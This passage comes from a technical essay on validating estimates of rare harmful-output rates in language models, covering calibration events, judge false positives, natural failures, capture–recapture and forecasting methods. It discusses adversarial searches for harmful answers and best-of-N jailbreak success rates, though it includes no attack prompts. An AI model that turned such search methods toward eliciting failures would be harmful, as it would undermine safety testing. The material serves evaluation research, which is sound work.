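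If the reference is noisy, correctly calibrated intervals will miss it too often. Suppose an estimate has a relative standard error of 10% and the reference has one of 15%. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 18%, so a correctly calibrated 95% interval for the estimate will contain the reference only 72% of the time. The remedy is to divide each difference by the combined standard error, √(SE² + SE_ref²), and check that about 95% of the results lie between −1.96 and 1.96.

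The direction of the misses also matters. Intervals that miss the known value equally often on both sides are merely too narrow. If nearly all the misses are below the known value, the method is probably failing to cover part of the failure region, and widening the intervals by a fixed factor won't fix that.

### A sampler that worked until events became rarer

Calibrating a method on events of known probability supports a claim about the target event only if the method behaves the same way on both. Yang and colleagues tested this directly. They applied the Markov chain sampler of Dorman and colleagues to five single-token events on GPT-2 Small, with outputs of ten tokens, and guided the chains by the average log-probability of the target token along the output. They ran ten chains at each of ten bias strengths, for 1,219 steps per chain, and added 6,090 direct samples, for a total of about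 128,000 outputs. By their accounting, this took 1.38 times as much compute as training their own proposal and drawing 128 outputs from it.

| Token | Reference | Share of hits, Dorman and colleagues' sampler | Its estimate | Estimate from Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.16×10⁻⁴ | 1.04×10⁻³ | 6.00×10⁻⁴ | 6.19×10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.15×10⁻⁵ | 6.67×10⁻⁵ | 7.40×10⁻⁶ | 7.48×10⁻⁶ |
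| iminary | 1.78×10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.42×10⁻⁶ |
| sembly | 1.18×10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.35×10⁻⁸ |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.44×10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.29×10⁻⁸ |

An analyst who had calibrated the chains on only the first two tokens would have found errors of 3% and 35% and might have trusted the method. On the third token, which is only about six times rarer than the second, the chains found nothing. Agreement between methods can also be weak evidence of accuracy. In the second row, two very different methods gave estimates within about 1% of each other, and both were 35% too low. The agreement was probably a coincidence, since the chains' estimate rests on only about eight hits.

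The paper leaves unclear whether the convergence statistics gave any warning. Yang and colleagues followed the original procedure and discarded a bias only when its R-hat exceeded 1.1. They write that chains "may fail to record event hits" while satisfying such diagnostics, but they don't give the R-hat values for these events or say how many biases the filter removed. The experiment therefore shows a failure to transfer from moderately rare events to rarer ones, but it doesn't show that the failed chains met the R-hat threshold. R-hat for the event itself would have been undefined, and R-hat for the guiding score could be close to 1 if all the chains moved freely among ordinary outputs.

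The share of hits did indicate a problem. The chains made the first token only 1.7 times as common as under the original model, and the second about 6 times. If they had also made the other three 6 times as common, the expected numbers of hits in 128,000 outputs would have been about 1.4, 0.09 and 0.01, so it is unsurprising that there were none. Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the chains' small, local changes, but a bias that was too weak would produce the same result. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it used one schedule of biases for all five tokens, without tuning it. This is a reason to record how much the method amplifies each calibration event and to work out whether the same amplification would be enough for the target.

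### What the test events must share with the target

Test events must be rare, but equally rare events can differ greatly in how hard their probabilities are to estimate. The table shows how many draws Yang and colleagues' trained proposals needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

| Event | Probability | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2 Small, 10-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 349 |
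| One token, GPT-2 Small, 30-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 255 |
| One token, GPT-2 Small, 50-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,103 |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,445 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, GPT-2 Small, 10-token outputs | 1.25×10⁻⁶ | 1,152 |
| The same three tokens in any order | 3.72×10⁻⁶ | 4,096 |

Length matters because the importance weight is a product with one factor per token. The trained proposals still worked at fifty tokens. Two simpler proposals, both versions of the cross-entropy method that adjust the model with a single steering vector, saved many samples on some ten-token tests but gave no measurable benefit at fifty. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, much longer than any output in these tests.

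The last two rows show the effect of the number of routes. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and a proposal for the second event has to cover all six. That proposal needed almost four times as many draws, even though the event was three times as common. A calibration set of single-route events would provide little evidence about a target with several routes, and it could not reveal the problem in the two-route example.

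The quality of the search signal is the hardest condition to meet. For single-token events, Yang and colleagues guided the search with the probability of the target token itself. They chose informative signals to isolate the problem of learning a proposal, but most real failures have no comparable signal. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a proposal to favour the token "connect" and then used it on events that also accepted other tokens or required additional ones. Error was lowest when the event matched the signal and grew as the two diverged. When an event accepts other tokens, it can occur by routes that the signal does not measure, just as the search in the two-route example misses B.

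The input distribution also matters. On the 4-layer model, Wu and Hilton's ITGIS had a loss of 0.99 on random English words and 2.30 on a template of word-and-letter pairs, where the best constant scored 2.50. MHIS scored 1.31 on the English words and 0.55 on the template. An analyst who had calibrated on English words would therefore have chosen ITGIS, the worse method on the template. However, Wu and Hilton found qualitatively the same results on the four distributions they used to develop their methods and the four they held back until the methods were final. They also tuned the temperature of each importance sampler on easier tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the tuned samplers still worked on the rarer ones. Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on more and rarer tokens would have helped moderately.

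If an analyst picks 60 calibration events and the target at random from one population, the chance that the method succeeds on all 60 and fails on the target is at most 1 in 61, because any of the 61 was equally likely to be the lone failure. But analysts never pick the target at random. They pick it because its probability is unknown, and the features that make that probability hard to measure directly, such as the event's rarity, its length or the need for a judge, are the ones most likely to make the method fail. Angell and colleagues' comparison with plain sampling reaches down to about 10⁻⁴, whereas their lowest estimate mentioned earlier, for a request to Phi-4, was 5.0×10⁻¹². Calibration provides no direct support over the seven orders of magnitude between those values.

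Planted failures can narrow the gap because the analyst controls their features. The analyst could plant ten failures in different styles of request, each with a probability close to the level of concern, then run the search with no information about them and measure what fraction of their total probability the estimate recovers. If the search recovers only the failures planted in garbled requests, it has a weakness that sixty accurate single-token estimates would not reveal. Success is still limited evidence, because the planted failures cover only the styles that the analyst thought of.

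### Errors made by the judge

Every test so far takes the failure label as given. If a judge supplies the label, the estimator converges to the rate at which the judge reports failures:

μ_judge = sμ + f(1 − μ).

Here s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it labels as failures. With a true rate of μ = 10⁻⁵, s = 0.9 and f = 10⁻⁴, the estimate is 1.09×10⁻⁴, about 11 times the true rate. When μ is much smaller than f, the estimate stays near f regardless of μ, so the procedure cannot measure failure rates far below the judge's false-positive rate.

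Convergence checks can't detect this floor or any other error by the judge, and comparison with brute force doesn't help if the same judge labels both samples. Angell and colleagues used one judge to label both their weighted and plain outputs, counting scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The agreement between the two supports their importance weights but doesn't test the judge. An analyst can avoid the problem by defining a failure as whatever the judge flags. Wu and Hilton suggest such a definition for buggy code, based on a second model's answer to a fixed question. The estimate is then correct by definition, but its connection to real harm still needs evidence.

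Running the judge on outputs known to be harmless measures its false-positive rate, f. If it flags none of n such outputs, then by the rule of three f is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Keeping false positives below a tenth of a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ means showing that f is under 10⁻⁶, which takes about 3 million harmless outputs. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ it takes 30 billion, which eliminates the saving from importance sampling. The harmless outputs must also resemble what the model produces in ordinary use, because a judge that never flags a recipe may still flag a refusal that repeats the harmful request.

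Reviewing the flagged outputs often takes less work. The analyst samples judged failures from the importance-sampling run, with probability proportional to their weights, and has people check them. In the example above, about 8 in every 100 would be real failures. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.09×10⁻⁴ gives an estimate of 8.7×10⁻⁶, with an uncertainty of about 3×10⁻⁶ from the review. This works only if the run has sampled both the false positives and the real failures well, but an adversarial search guided by the judge's score tends to find outputs that the judge wrongly flags.

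Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal the failures that the judge passed. If the judge misses 10% of failures at random, the estimate is 10% too low, which hardly matters at this scale. If it misses every failure on route B, the estimate loses 90% of the probability, just as it would if the search had never reached that route. Testing the judge on known harmful outputs of several kinds, and calculating s separately for each kind, can reveal this second kind of error.

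## Checking an estimate against failures and estimates obtained in other ways

Ordinary use of a model can reveal failures that a search never reaches. A failure found by naive sampling, or in a deployment log that records every kind of failure equally reliably, is a random draw from the failures under the original distribution p. In the two-route example, 90% of these failures come from route B, which a typical run of the search misses entirely.

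### The weight of a natural failure

An analyst who can evaluate both p and the proposal q can compute a natural failure's importance weight and compare it with the weights in the run. A failure from B has a weight of 0.9, which is 450,000 times the weight of every failure in the typical run (2×10⁻⁶). Drawing it once would have added 0.9/1,000 to an estimate of 10⁻⁶, so the estimate must omit failures like it. The chance of detecting the problem this way is 90% with one natural failure and 99% with two.

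The check also works when coverage worsens gradually. In the continuum example, half of all natural failures have a larger weight than any failure in the representative run. Among five natural failures, there is a 97% chance that at least one has such a weight.

Natural failures have larger weights on average than the run's failures, even when the proposal is adequate, because the proposal oversamples failures with small weights. Resampling the run's failures in proportion to their weights makes the comparison fair. If the run covered the failures well, the resampled failures and the natural ones should have a similar spread of weights. In the typical run, all the weights are equal, so resampling changes nothing and 0.9 is still far outside their range.

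Natural failures can also correct the run's standard error. If w̄ is their average weight in the long run, then

(relative standard error)² = (w̄/μ − 1)/N,

because the average of w(x)²f(x) over draws from q is μw̄. In the example, w̄ = 0.1 × 2×10⁻⁶ + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a relative standard error of 900% at N = 1,000. An analyst who doesn't know μ and uses the run's estimate of 10⁻⁶ gets about 2,800%. Both figures rule out the 3% that the run gave for itself.

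The weight test can miss a mixing problem in Markov chains. In the tilted version of the example, failures from A and B have the same weight, so a natural failure from B looks normal even if no chain has visited B. The analyst should instead check whether the chains reach the natural failure's route.

### Estimating the failure rate in reverse

Natural failures also give an estimate of μ that runs in the opposite direction. Importance sampling averages p(x)/q(x) over draws from q. The reverse calculation averages q(x)/p(x) over natural failures, which have distribution p(x)f(x)/μ:

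Σ [p(x)f(x)/μ] · [q(x)/p(x)] = Σ q(x)f(x)/μ = r/μ.

Here r is the share of proposal draws that fail, which the run measures well. The identity requires p to be positive for every failure that q can produce. Dividing r by the average ratio then gives μ. The two-route example confirms it:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of natural failures | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| q/p | 500,000 | 1.1 |
| Contribution to the average | 50,000 | 1 |

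The average is about 5×10⁴, and 0.5/(5×10⁴) = 10⁻⁵, the true rate. The calculation works because the run measured route A's failure rate accurately, at 10⁻⁶, and the natural failures show that A accounts for only a tenth of all failures.

The average ratio can't be negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it just as it does to the ordinary estimate, where it gives a lower bound on μ. If R is the average ratio in a sample of natural failures, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

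μ < r/(δR).

Replacing r with 1 keeps the bound valid without having to estimate r, and in the example this only doubles it. The next table shows what ten natural failures would give with r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05:

| Failures from A among the ten | Chance | Reverse estimate of μ | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.45 | None below 1 |
| 1 | 39% | 10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 19% | 5×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
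| 3 | 6% | 3.3×10⁻⁶ | 6.7×10⁻⁵ |

The reverse estimate is far too high when the sample contains nothing from A, and the ordinary estimate is too low when the run contains nothing from B. If the ordinary estimate is 10⁻⁶ and the reverse estimate is 0.45, the search and the natural failures hardly overlap.

The reverse estimate is also inefficient. It takes about 900 natural failures to reach a relative standard error of 10%. If the analyst knows how many uses produced those failures, dividing the number of failures by the number of uses gives a relative standard error of about 3%. The reverse estimate is therefore most useful when the analyst has failures but no record of how many uses produced them.

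### Bounds from both directions

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, develop a more powerful version of this idea. They estimate the marginal likelihood, the probability that a statistical model assigns to a dataset after summing over the model's unknown parameters and hidden variables. The forward run starts from the prior, the distribution of those unknowns before seeing the data. It moves through a series of intermediate distributions to the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data. The reverse run starts from an exact draw from the posterior and goes back through the same series.

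The forward run gives an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, so it rarely overestimates by much, while the reverse run gives an unbiased estimate of the reciprocal, so it rarely underestimates by much. Each of these errors has a chance below 5% of exceeding a factor of 20. Both estimates converge to the true value as the number of intermediate steps grows. Small steps matter because a single jump between very different distributions, like the reverse calculation above, can give an extremely poor bound even with exact samples.

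In rare-failure estimation, a natural failure takes the place of the exact posterior draw. An analyst could run a chain from ordinary inputs towards failures under increasingly strict conditions, then start another chain at a natural failure and relax the same conditions one by one.

The upper bound requires an exact starting draw. Grosse and colleagues warn that if the draw comes from a Markov chain that missed a mode, the supposed upper bound can fall below the true value. Wu and Hilton's estimate of the normalising constant also relies on a reciprocal average, and it is too low for the same reason when chains miss route B.

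Grosse and colleagues draw the unknowns from the prior and simulate a dataset from them, which makes those unknowns an exact posterior draw for that dataset. They know of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data, and they use simulated data to judge how well a method is likely to perform on similar real data.

Planted failures offer the same advantage. If the planted rule is that every string beginning with a3f09c fails, the analyst can draw exactly from the planted failures by writing those six characters and filling in the rest at random. Averaging q/p over these draws gives the factor by which the proposal makes that route more common, even if the search never found it. The factor would be 500,000 for a route like A and about 1.1 for a route like B.

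### The cost and bias of natural failures

Finding one natural failure takes an average of 1/μ draws from p, or 100,000 draws at μ = 10⁻⁵ and a billion at 10⁻⁹. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur under deployment-like prompts, loses resolution for sufficiently rare events. Deployment provides more draws, but someone still has to recognise the failures. At μ = 10⁻⁵, a model that answers a million queries a day gives about ten failing answers among the million.

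Another obstacle is that nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will write a particular prompt. If the search generates its own prompts, the analyst must build a model of what users write before calculating the weight of a logged failure. This isn't necessary if the search alters only the model's outputs and takes prompts from the same source as deployment, because the prompt's probability appears in both p and q and cancels.

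Reported incidents are easier to collect, but they are a biased sample because people report the failures they notice. A garbled exchange is more noticeable than an ordinary-looking request with a harmful answer. If users report every failure from A but only one in a hundred from B, about 92% of reports come from A, and the reverse estimate is 1.1×10⁻⁶. This is close to the search's estimate of 10⁻⁶, but both are too low by a factor of nine or ten.

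The weight test is much less sensitive to this bias because it needs only one failure from B, whereas the reverse estimate needs the correct proportions. Even with such skewed reporting, 30 reports have a 92% chance of including at least one from B. Biased reports can therefore prove that coverage is poor, but not that it is good.

### Estimating how many routes remain undiscovered

When natural failures are unavailable, an analyst can compare the routes found by two searches. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what fraction of a second catch is already marked.

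Suppose one search finds 12 failure routes, a second finds 10, and 6 are found by both. The second search finds half of the first search's routes. If it also finds half of all routes, the total is 10/0.5 = 20. Together the searches find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different routes, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that one search is equally likely to find a route whether or not the other search found it. Adversarial searches usually violate this assumption, because some routes are easy for every search. Suppose there are 20 easy routes, which each search finds with probability 0.6, and 80 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.05. On average, each search finds 16 routes, and about 7.4 appear in both lists. The formula gives 16²/7.4, or about 35 routes, when there are 100.

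A route that neither search can reach has no effect on the calculation, so the estimated total can be too low. The lists of 12 and 10 routes would still give a total of 20 if there were another 20 routes that neither search could reach. Searches that specialise in different kinds of route can make the estimate too high. If one finds only garbled prompts and the other only role-play requests, their lists may have no routes in common, which would make the estimated total infinite.

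Capture–recapture also counts every route equally, however probable it is. In the two-route example, if two searches each find only A, their results overlap completely and the formula estimates that A is the only route, even though the missed route accounts for 90% of the failure probability.

Replacing the second search with natural failures solves this problem, because natural sampling finds routes in proportion to their probability. If 30 unbiased natural failures all belong to routes that the run has already found, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the other routes account for less than about 10% of the failure probability. If the run has also measured the known routes accurately, the true rate is at most about 11% above its estimate. In the two-route example, about 27 of the 30 failures would come from route B.

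### Extrapolating from internal activations

A different estimation method can serve as a check if it depends on different assumptions, but agreement between the two methods does not prove that either estimate is right. Grosse and colleagues report the statistician Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same answer with high confidence and still be far from the truth.

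Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a failing input. Wu and Hilton's QLD splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent. It combines the parts from 65,536 ordinary inputs in about 4.3 billion ways and calculates the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

How much recombining the two parts helps depends on how they contribute to the failure. In a simplified case where the parts are normally distributed and contribute equally, the required sample falls from about 1/μ to about 1/√μ. At μ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. If only one part matters, recombining them gives no advantage.

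QLD was less accurate overall than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of input. On the 4-layer model, its Itakura–Saito loss was 1.57 for random English words, compared with 2.70 for the best constant estimate. For hexadecimal strings it was 2.43, hardly better than the constant estimate's 2.48. With many more samples, QLD's loss fell but levelled off above importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton attribute this limit to the independence assumption.

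If QLD gives a much higher estimate than importance sampling, the search may have missed a route, or the activation parts may not be independent. A new search or a few natural failures can help distinguish these explanations. Agreement between the two estimates is useful evidence because QLD doesn't share the search's bias toward failures that are easy to find, but both methods can still miss the same route. In the two-route example, a sample of 65,536 ordinary inputs has a 55% chance of including none from route B. If B produces an unusual cluster of activations, recombining activations from the other inputs may never reproduce it.

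### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Another approach, used by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is to estimate the probability that each query in an evaluation set produces a failure, then extrapolate to the highest such probability in a much larger set. They convert each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score. This assumes that the scores have a Gumbel tail, a standard form in extreme value theory.

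For example, suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, and the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is about 0.017.

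Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were very wrong. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

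An analyst can't compare the highest query risk directly with the failure probability μ, because they are different quantities. But Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when n queries each receive one answer. This is roughly 1 − e^(−nμ), so an aggregate risk of 63% at 100,000 queries corresponds to μ = 10⁻⁵.

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with optimisation. They say optimisation can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching the wrong kind of input. Forecasting avoids that bias because its queries come from the distribution of interest. If the forecast is higher than the importance-sampling estimate, a likely explanation is that the search missed risky queries, though the tail may also bend away from the fitted line. The analyst can test the fit by measuring a few thousand more queries.

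Even if the two estimates agree, both may miss a rare kind of query. If route B consists of nine prompts in a million, each of which always fails, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has less than a 1% chance of containing one. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and always drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution.

### Interpolating between a safe and a compliant model

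If the analyst has a less safe variant of the model, they can also estimate the failure rate by blending the two models' next-token scores. A setting α controls the blend, from the less safe variant at α = 0 to the original model at α = 1. The analyst measures the failure rate at settings where failures are common, fits a straight line to its logarithm as a function of α, and extends the line to α = 1. The relationship is not guaranteed to stay linear, so it is sensible to test whether a line fitted to the first few points predicts the next measurable one.

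The method can easily agree with importance sampling for the wrong reason if the same compliant variant is also the proposal. Suppose the rate of route A falls from 0.5 to 10⁻⁶ along a straight line as α rises from 0 to 1, while the rate of route B stays near 10⁻⁵. With 100 outputs per setting, the analyst can measure rates down to about 1%, which A reaches at α ≈ 0.3. B is too rare to detect at any measured setting, so extending the line to α = 1 gives 10⁻⁶, the same wrong answer as the search. A compliant variant produced by a different kind of training would make a better check.

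### Black-box splitting and repeated attacks

Eshra and colleagues use a method called RareTrap to estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's internals. RareTrap draws a vector of 200 normally distributed numbers and converts it into a 40-token prompt using the token representations of a second, surrogate model. It then applies splitting, with the severity of the response as the score, so it too depends on its chains exploring each level well. They tested it on excessively long answers and on answers that degenerate into repetition.

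In four configurations, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons, and even their lowest estimate elsewhere was about 2×10⁻⁴.

Their results also show why two estimates must refer to the same original distribution to be comparable. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts, so estimates made with different surrogates measure different quantities. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated probability of an overlong answer fell from 0.545 to 0.0093 when the surrogate changed. For a fair cross-check, an analyst could run importance sampling on the same 200-number vectors, whose distribution is known exactly. Disagreement would point to poor coverage in one of the methods, or to tied scores, which Eshra and colleagues acknowledge can bias their method. Agreement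 would be reassuring only to the extent that the two methods explore different kinds of prompt.

Other work forecasts how risk grows when an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share that succeed within n attempts, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

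S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^a,

where a is a fitted parameter that describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a = 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6.05 in the worst case. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate was off by 12.04 points on average, partly because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one.

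The beta model can be compared with importance sampling only if each attempt is a new answer to the same unmodified request. If importance sampling gives request i a failure probability μᵢ, the predicted share of requests that fail within N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − μᵢ)^N. Suppose this gives 60% at 1,000 attempts and the beta model gives 80%. The proposal may be missing ways in which some requests fail, or the beta distribution may fit the low-risk requests badly. At this scale, the analyst can check both predictions directly by sampling 1,000 answers to each request. If the observed share matches one of them, that supports the method's estimates for requests that fail about once in a thousand answers, but it is almost no evidence about requests that fail once in a billion.
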